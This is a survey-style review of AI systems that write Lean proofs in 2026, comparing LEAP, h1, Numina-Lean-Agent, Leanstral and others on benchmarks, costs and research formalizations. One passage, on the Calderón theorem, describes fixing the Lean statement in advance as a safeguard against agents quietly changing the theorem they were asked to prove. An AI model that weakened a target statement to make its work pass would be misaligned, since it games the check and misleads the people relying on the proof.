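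Without lemma sharing, LEAP solved 34 problems, two fewer than Numina-Lean-Agent with Opus 4.5. Another run could easily reverse a difference of two, so the two systems are about level. Dividing a theorem into lemmas and reviewing each plan therefore gave LEAP no visible advantage over a coding agent that organizes its own work. LEAP took a six-problem lead only when it could also reuse lemmas between plans. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than Opus 4.5, so some of that lead may come from the model.

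In June, LEAP's closest rival was Aristotle, a specialized system that solved 29 problems. In the November results, Numina-Lean-Agent, a coding agent that uses general-purpose models, solved 36. This supports the June claim that general-purpose models can outperform specialized provers, but LEAP is now one of at least two examples.

### Whether the change of model handicapped Numina-Lean-Agent

Liu and colleagues give three reasons for using a general coding agent as a prover. One is that switching to a better base model can improve performance without any training. But on Lean-IMO-Bench, replacing Opus 4.5 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the score from 36 to 20. Either Gemini is much worse at this work or the agent didn't work well with it.

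Other results suggest that Gemini is probably not the only reason for the low score. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved at least 24 problems in every version of Xu and colleagues' 32-turn loop, which gave it error messages and, in some versions, library search. Numina-Lean-Agent was designed to provide both, plus a prose prover that made a large difference on the Putnam. An agent with more tools should not normally do worse than a bare loop with the same model. The low score suggests that the adapted version was not making good use of Gemini's abilities, although a smaller budget could also explain it.

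In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran many models in a simple agent they built at Meta. The agent, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, see the errors after every edit and search mathlib. When a submitted proof fails, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 proved all 12 Putnam problems from 2025 at an average cost of $7.12. With Opus 4.5, it proved seven of the 12 at a total cost of $1,429. The two runs used different Lean versions of the problems, so the comparison isn't exact, but Gemini was clearly ahead. In Numina-Lean-Agent, Opus was ahead of Gemini.

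Moalla and colleagues found a similar reversal on a fixed set of 100 older Putnam problems. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, did worse than Opus 4.5 in Requena and colleagues' older agent but outperformed it in h1 at the same budget. With a limit of $20 per problem, Flash solved 18 problems in the older agent and 69 in h1.

One simple reason is that the older agent required the model to write the lines that load parts of mathlib, and Requena and colleagues traced 56% of Flash's errors to mistakes in those lines. In h1, the file already loads all of mathlib, so the model can't make those mistakes. A researcher who had tested the two models only in the older agent might have concluded that Flash was bad at proving theorems, when many of its errors came from loading mathlib incorrectly.

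Nobody has shown that bad imports caused Numina-Lean-Agent's low score with Gemini. There are other ways in which a coding agent can suit one model better than another. Numina-Lean-Agent runs on Claude Code, a product that Anthropic built for its own models. Claude Code also leaves many decisions to the model, such as when to run a check and when to stop. Moalla and colleagues found that even a Claude model sometimes stopped without calling the final check, or gave up after a rejection. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or above:

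| How Claude Opus 4.8 worked | FATE-X problems solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with its built-in tools | 63 of 100 |
| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 73 of 100 |
| h1 | 83 of 100 |

Much of the last step probably comes from persistence, because h1 starts another round whenever a proof fails, even if the model would have stopped. LEAP is similar in this respect. Its procedure fixes when the model writes a plan, when Lean checks the code and what happens after a failure, so a model's tendency to give up early would hurt its results less in LEAP than in a coding agent.

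So the 22-problem gap can be real and still be weak evidence about the graph's effect. If Gemini did badly in Numina-Lean-Agent because it stopped early or misused the tools, a simple loop that kept it working would close part of the gap without any lemmas. Xu and colleagues' best loop solved 31 problems, which closes half of it. The score of 20 is best read as the result of one adaptation rather than the most a coding agent could do with Gemini.

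### LEAP with other models

LEAP's main tests all use Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an appendix on limitations, Kung and colleagues report single runs with other models on the Basic set. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a discussion partner, LEAP solved 27 of the 30 problems (90.0%). With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it solved 26 (86.6%). In the main result, from two rollouts with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved 25.

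These runs are good evidence that LEAP's procedure doesn't depend on one particular model, but much weaker evidence about which model is best. A difference of one or two problems between single runs could easily be luck, and the Basic set leaves little room for improvement. One of its 30 statements is false, so at most 29 can be proved, and LEAP had already solved all 24 problems outside geometry with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main version solved one of the six geometry problems. The version with Opus 4.5 must have solved at least three of them to reach 27, and the version with Flash at least two.

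The Advanced set would be a better test, because LEAP still fails on 13 of its problems. It would also help to complete the comparison with Numina-Lean-Agent:

| Agent | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 20 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| LEAP | 42 of 60 | 27 of 30, Basic set only |

LEAP with Opus 4.5 would need to solve ten of the 30 Advanced problems to overtake Numina-Lean-Agent's total of 36. That seems achievable, since LEAP solved 17 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The size of the lead would show how much LEAP's structure adds for a model that already works well in a coding agent. The comparison would still be imperfect because LEAP's Opus run included help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a Gemini model took part in every one of these LEAP runs.

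The effects of the model and the framework can't simply be added together. Changing the model made a difference of 16 problems out of 60 in Numina-Lean-Agent, but one or two out of 30 in LEAP. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two agents differed by 22 problems. Requena and colleagues concluded from their own tests that an agent framework amplifies the differences between models, because stronger models gain more from it. The h1 results complicate this conclusion, since which model looks stronger can depend on the framework. A fair test of a framework therefore needs several models, and enough work on each rival framework to make sure it runs properly with all of them.

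### Limitations and the case for combining models

Kung and colleagues acknowledge other limits. LEAP has no specialized tools for geometry, and it solved two of the 14 geometry problems in the main test. Its search can also require a lot of computation, because each division into lemmas creates more goals, and each goal may need several plans. They suggest that future systems choose better between branches, propose better lemmas and decide more carefully how much computation to use on each part.

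They also leave open whether specialized provers could improve LEAP. They consider these models too limited to direct a proof, but think a general-purpose model could plan the argument while a specialized one proved the small steps. They did not test this because they wanted to show what general-purpose models could do without such help.

The economic case for this design is simple. Suppose that a general-purpose model can prove a lemma at a cost of g, and that a specialized prover costs s per lemma and succeeds with probability p. Trying the specialized prover first, and calling the general-purpose model only if it fails, costs on average

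s + (1 − p)g

This is less than g when p is greater than s/g. If the specialized prover costs a tenth as much as the general-purpose model, it saves money as long as it proves more than one lemma in ten, even if the general-purpose model is better at proving them.

However, that success rate could be low on the lemmas LEAP produces. LEAP's plans often introduce their own definitions, like the number K in the polynomial problem, and specialized provers did much worse on TaoBench as the number of unfamiliar definitions grew. LEAP would therefore need to choose which lemmas to send to these provers.

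Existing combinations have had mixed results. In AlphaProof Nexus, adding AlphaProof to the basic agent saved money on only some of the problems. Hilbert, which pairs Gemini 3.1 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, solved 13 problems on Lean-IMO-Bench, while LEAP solved 34 without shared lemmas. But Hilbert also differs from LEAP in ways other than its use of a specialized prover. A direct test would let Goedel-Prover try each of LEAP's lemmas first, keep the rest of the system unchanged, and compare the number of proofs at the same total cost.

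## Lean provers from July to December 2026

LEAP used a general-purpose model with no special training in Lean and built an elaborate framework around it. Over the next six months, some teams kept training models for Lean, and others built larger frameworks. A third group gave a strong general-purpose model little more than Lean's feedback, a few search tools and a large budget. By October, this simple approach matched or beat the alternatives on several benchmarks. For the longest proofs, teams still divided the work into lemmas.

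### Leanstral 1.5, a new specialized prover

On 2 July 2026, a month after LEAP appeared, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* introduced a specialized prover that anyone can download and use. The model has 119 billion parameters but activates only 6 billion at a time, so it takes little compute to run.

Mistral trained Leanstral in three stages, ending with reinforcement learning in two environments. In one, the model receives a theorem, submits a proof or disproof, reads the compiler's errors and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, it edits files, runs shell commands and uses Lean's language server, the program that shows goals and errors in a code editor. It also learns to keep working after compaction, when a summary replaces a long record of earlier work. Leanstral therefore learned in training to do much of what LEAP's framework makes Gemini do.

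Leanstral solved all of miniF2F, 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench and 34 of the 100 doctoral-level algebra problems in FATE-X. The PutnamBench score counts problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. It rose with the token limit, from 44 at 50,000 tokens per attempt to 493 at 1 million and 587 at 4 million. Mistral AI puts the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with at least $300 for Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved seven fewer problems.

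Less than four months later, Moalla and colleagues reported better results from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model. In their simple agent, h1, it solved 598 PutnamBench problems for about $1.08 each, with one run per problem. It also solved 43 FATE-X problems.

Leanstral is still used in larger systems. *Magenta* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model reasons in prose, another translates into Lean and Leanstral writes the proofs. If the reasoning model is downloadable, a team can run the whole pipeline on its own computers. Running it locally doesn't require a specialized prover, though, because DeepSeek V4 Flash is also downloadable.

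### Simple and elaborate frameworks with the same model

Moalla and colleagues built h1 to test whether elaborate frameworks are worth using. It keeps a model working with Lean's feedback and regular summaries of its progress, but doesn't require the model to plan or divide the theorem into lemmas.

On PutnamBench, h1 did about as well as Goedel-Architect, which plans a whole proof as a blueprint, when both used DeepSeek V4 Flash:

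| System | PutnamBench problems solved | Estimated cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5, eight attempts | 587 of 672 | $4 |
| Goedel-Architect with DeepSeek V4 Flash, four attempts and prose proofs | 597 of 672 | $1.47 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, one attempt | 598 of 672 | $1.08 |
| Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | $74 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, extra attempts on the last two problems | 672 of 672 | $17.86 |

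Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* describes the commercial system that completed the benchmark in August 2026. The system's proofs use about 18 lemmas each and take six hours on average.

The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus is closer to LEAP's situation, because both sides used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the five Erdős problems that every system in the comparison solved at least once, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121 per success. The full AlphaProof Nexus system succeeded 76% of the time, at $317 per success. The full system also solved a sixth problem, number 125, on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended with Lean timing out.

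MerLean, a framework that assigns fixed roles to its agents, also kept a small lead over h1. With Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean proved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and h1 proved 9. With the next model, Opus 4.8, h1 proved 13. Moalla and colleagues expect newer models to keep shrinking such gaps, though they acknowledge that MerLean would probably improve with them too.

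Across 707 problems, they found only two that an elaborate framework solved and h1 did not. In some of these comparisons, h1 had repeated attempts or a newer model, so the count somewhat favors h1. They did not test LEAP.

A simple loop still needs careful design. Without its search tools, its access to the language server and its tool for testing fragments of code, h1 solved 49 of 100 Putnam problems instead of 69. The interval between summaries matters as well:

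| Turns before each summary | Putnam problems solved, Gemini 3 Flash | FATE-X problems solved, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| 10 | 72 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| 200 | 60 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

The model keeps losing track of its progress with one turn, and it does worse with 200 because the record grows so long, even though rereading the record takes little compute.

LEVER's developers credited shorter contexts for its win over an agent that worked in one long conversation. Regular summaries also shorten the context, but they don't require a graph of lemmas. A fair test of such a graph should therefore compare it with an agent that summarizes its work at well-chosen intervals.

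### Stronger models in the same simple framework

ProofBench shows what a change of model can do when the framework stays the same. Vals AI gives each language model 40 turns on each of 100 problems from graduate-level textbooks and exams. The model can search mathlib, run Lean code and submit one proof. These are some of the scores from 29 October 2026:

| System | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
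|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 |
| Aleph Prover | 100 | $9.35 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99 | $0.78 |
| Aristotle | 86 | Not recorded |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | $0.78 |

Aleph Prover and Aristotle ran in their own frameworks. Aleph Prover first scored 99, then solved the last problem for $113 when Vals AI raised its cost limit from $75 to $500.

LEAP's main model is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within about eight months of that model's release, its successor solved 73 more problems with the same tools at the same average cost. Part of this gap may come from how models handle a turn limit. Vals AI found that many models use up their 40 turns without submitting anything, and one low-scoring model proved nearly everything it did submit.

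With more time, Gemini 3.1 Pro can do hard mathematics in Lean. In h1, it proved 81 of the FATE-X problems at an average of $113 each, about 145 times the cost on ProofBench, though the problems differ. A framework that keeps a model working can therefore make up for some of the model's weakness, and this costs less with a stronger model.

The 2026 olympiad provided a test on new problems. Four systems proved all six in Lean, using statements that the company Axiom had written:

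| System | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | About $8 |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | $21 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $54 |
| AxiomProver | Not reported |

Two years earlier, AlphaProof had proved only three of that year's six problems. The result with Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most relevant to LEAP, because h1 used the same model as LEAP but without a lemma graph or a reviewer. Google had released the model before the contest, so the solutions can't have been in its training data.

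Zhou's Maestro had scored 59 of 60 on Lean-IMO-Bench by October, so LEAP's 42 was the best score for about four months at most. The benchmark now has little room to measure differences between strong provers.

### The Lean leaderboard

Researchers needed harder tests, and Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, also called lean-eval, provides them. Solvers write Lean proofs of difficult theorems, most of which mathematicians have already proved in prose. Solvers may follow the published proof, so the leaderboard mainly tests formalization. A solution only has to be correct, even if its code is unreadable or useless for other projects.

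The maintainers chose mostly problems that the public models available at launch could not solve. They typically dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it in a single query. Aristotle's leaderboard position therefore understates its ability relative to systems that the maintainers did not use to filter problems.

Each theorem statement is in a trusted file, and solvers put their proofs in separate files. Lean's *Comparator* program decides whether a submission proves the original statement. It can use a second kernel, Nanoda, and Lean's leaderboard rules require a second kernel. With two kernels, a bug in one could let a false proof through only if the other also missed the mistake. Solvers can keep their proofs private or agree to have them published two months after acceptance.

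ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of Lean's rankings with 45 theorems. AxiomProver later led with 264, and made its latest submission on 15 October. Humanfia, a team that also appears in the olympiad table, was second with 262, using general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This near tie doesn't show whether special training helps, because it is unclear from Axiom's description of its prover whether its models had any. The rankings also count solved theorems without adjusting for cost, human help or the number of failed attempts.

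Humanfia's notes give more detail about frameworks. In the olympiad and Putnam tests, the team used a simple loop that restarted a coding agent each round. For at least two of the hardest theorems on the leaderboard, it used an orchestrator called Lean Option Tree. Agents repeatedly split the theorem into smaller statements, which they cannot change afterward, and prove those in parallel. Lean checks every step. This procedure closely resembles LEAP's but runs on a much larger scale.

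One of those theorems is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl had proved in prose. It states that any set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have dimension 3. The run began with notes on the route, the cited papers and a few Lean lemmas. The other theorem, by Pardon, is about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. Its proof fills 5,271 Lean files, some with code adapted from other projects, and took 43 minutes to check on 16 processors.

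### When Lean entered the research proofs of autumn 2026

In a research project, an agent can use Lean to test each step as it works or to confirm an argument that already exists. Three results from the autumn differ in this respect:

| Result | AI system | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers on class groups | Cogentic, with an unreleased Gemini 4 model | Formal proofs of the main theorems in two prose papers |
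| Convergence of chemical reactions | GPT-6 Astra in ClawsGO Science | A check on each formal step as the model wrote it |
| A uniqueness theorem for electrical measurements | OpenAI Codex, with some Claude Code | A fixed statement first, then a formal proof |

Cogentic is a Google DeepMind system that coordinates several agents. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that on 2 December DeepMind released two papers from Cogentic's work. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the system and also used another agent, Aletheia 2. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reports that the papers run to 261 pages. Thang Luong, one of LEAP's authors, leads the program that produced them.

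The main theorem concerns class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorization. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). In 1984, Cohen and Lenstra predicted how often different class groups occur. Cogentic proved one of their predictions, about the members of a class group that give the identity when five copies are combined. The average number of such members is exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields, which are number systems built from the square root of a negative number. Every class group has at least one such member, the identity, and any with more than one has at least five, so at most a quarter of these fields have more than one.

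DeepMind also formalized the main theorems of both papers in Lean, using only Lean's standard axioms. Neither news report describes DeepMind using Lean to find the argument. The company had not released the Lean code by 5 December, so outsiders couldn't compare the formal statements with the theorems in the papers. In late November, a separate Google team published its Lean code along with a proof of the three-dimensional Hadwiger covering conjecture, which states that eight smaller copies of any convex body can cover it.

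*Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026), which concerns whether certain reversible chemical reactions settle into equilibrium, used Lean at an earlier stage. Lean's kernel checked each formal step as soon as GPT-6 Astra wrote it. The kernel couldn't check the handwritten parts of the argument or whether the code matched the paper, so three parallel review sessions did.

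*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) shows a simple safeguard against agents changing the statement they are asked to prove. Calderón's problem is whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine its conductivity inside. The researchers published the Lean statement on 8 October, before the agents began formalizing the proof. A reader can run a short script to confirm that the statement hasn't changed, so the agents can't have made the theorem easier. The researchers credit two general coding agents and no specialized prover.

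### Formal Papers

In December, Google DeepMind also released Formal Papers, a collection of published mathematics and computer science that AI models, including Gemini 4, have translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports 27,939 papers, dating from before 1500 to 2026. A library called PaperLib stores definitions and theorems that several papers can use.

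Many papers rely on results that nobody has yet put into Lean. The project adds some of these as axioms, which it calls megatheorems, and records them for each paper. An invented example shows the effect:

```lean
import Mathlib

axiom fermat_last (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem no_cubes (a b c : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) : a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3 :=
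  fermat_last a b c 3 (by norm_num) ha hb hc

#print axioms no_cubes
```

Lean accepts `no_cubes`, but the proof assumes Fermat's Last Theorem. The last line lists the axioms the proof uses, including `fermat_last`. Replacing that axiom with a formal proof would remove the assumption. A mistake in the axiom would put every result that relies on it in doubt.

DeepMind warns that the translations may contain errors and that a mismatch with the original doesn't necessarily mean the paper is wrong. Checking each paper for even ten minutes would take one person more than two years of full-time work. AI can do part of this checking. For example, *Turing Agent* (2026) measures separately whether Lean accepts a translated theorem and whether GPT-6.1 Sol judges that it keeps the original meaning.

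Provers can also expose bad statements by disproving them. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures, it settled eight. It also found several faulty statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that was false because it was missing an assumption.

### How long LEAP's design keeps its advantage

The advantage may already be gone for contest problems. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 proved Putnam problems including A5, which LEAP never proved without its reviewer. The two systems used different Lean versions of the problem, but h1's success suggests that the reviewer mainly corrected a weakness of LEAP's method. An agent that must keep proposing lemmas can do so without getting closer to a proof, and h1 avoids this because it never has to divide the problem.

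Nobody has published a score for h1 on Lean-IMO-Bench, where LEAP solved 11 more problems than a simple loop. That loop stopped after 32 turns, while one of h1's successful proofs on other problems took 1,123 rounds of many turns each. A longer loop could probably close much of the gap, though LEAP might also solve more with a larger budget.

The design is more promising for proofs too long for one model to keep track of. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that h1 works on a single file. They say that larger projects need parallel agents that share intermediate results, and cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in which some 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Such agents need a reliable record of which statements they have proved and which remain. LEAP's graph provides one, as do Humanfia's orchestrator and the platform behind Anthropic's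 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Stronger models will probably be able to write longer proofs without such a record. In h1, GPT-5.2 proved A5 by itself for $81.52. Numina-Lean-Agent had needed a subagent and a far larger budget to prove the same Lean statement. Moalla and colleagues propose giving agents ways to communicate and manage files but letting them decide how to divide the work. If that succeeds on large projects, agents would no longer need LEAP's fixed search procedure, but they could still use a graph like LEAP's as shared memory.
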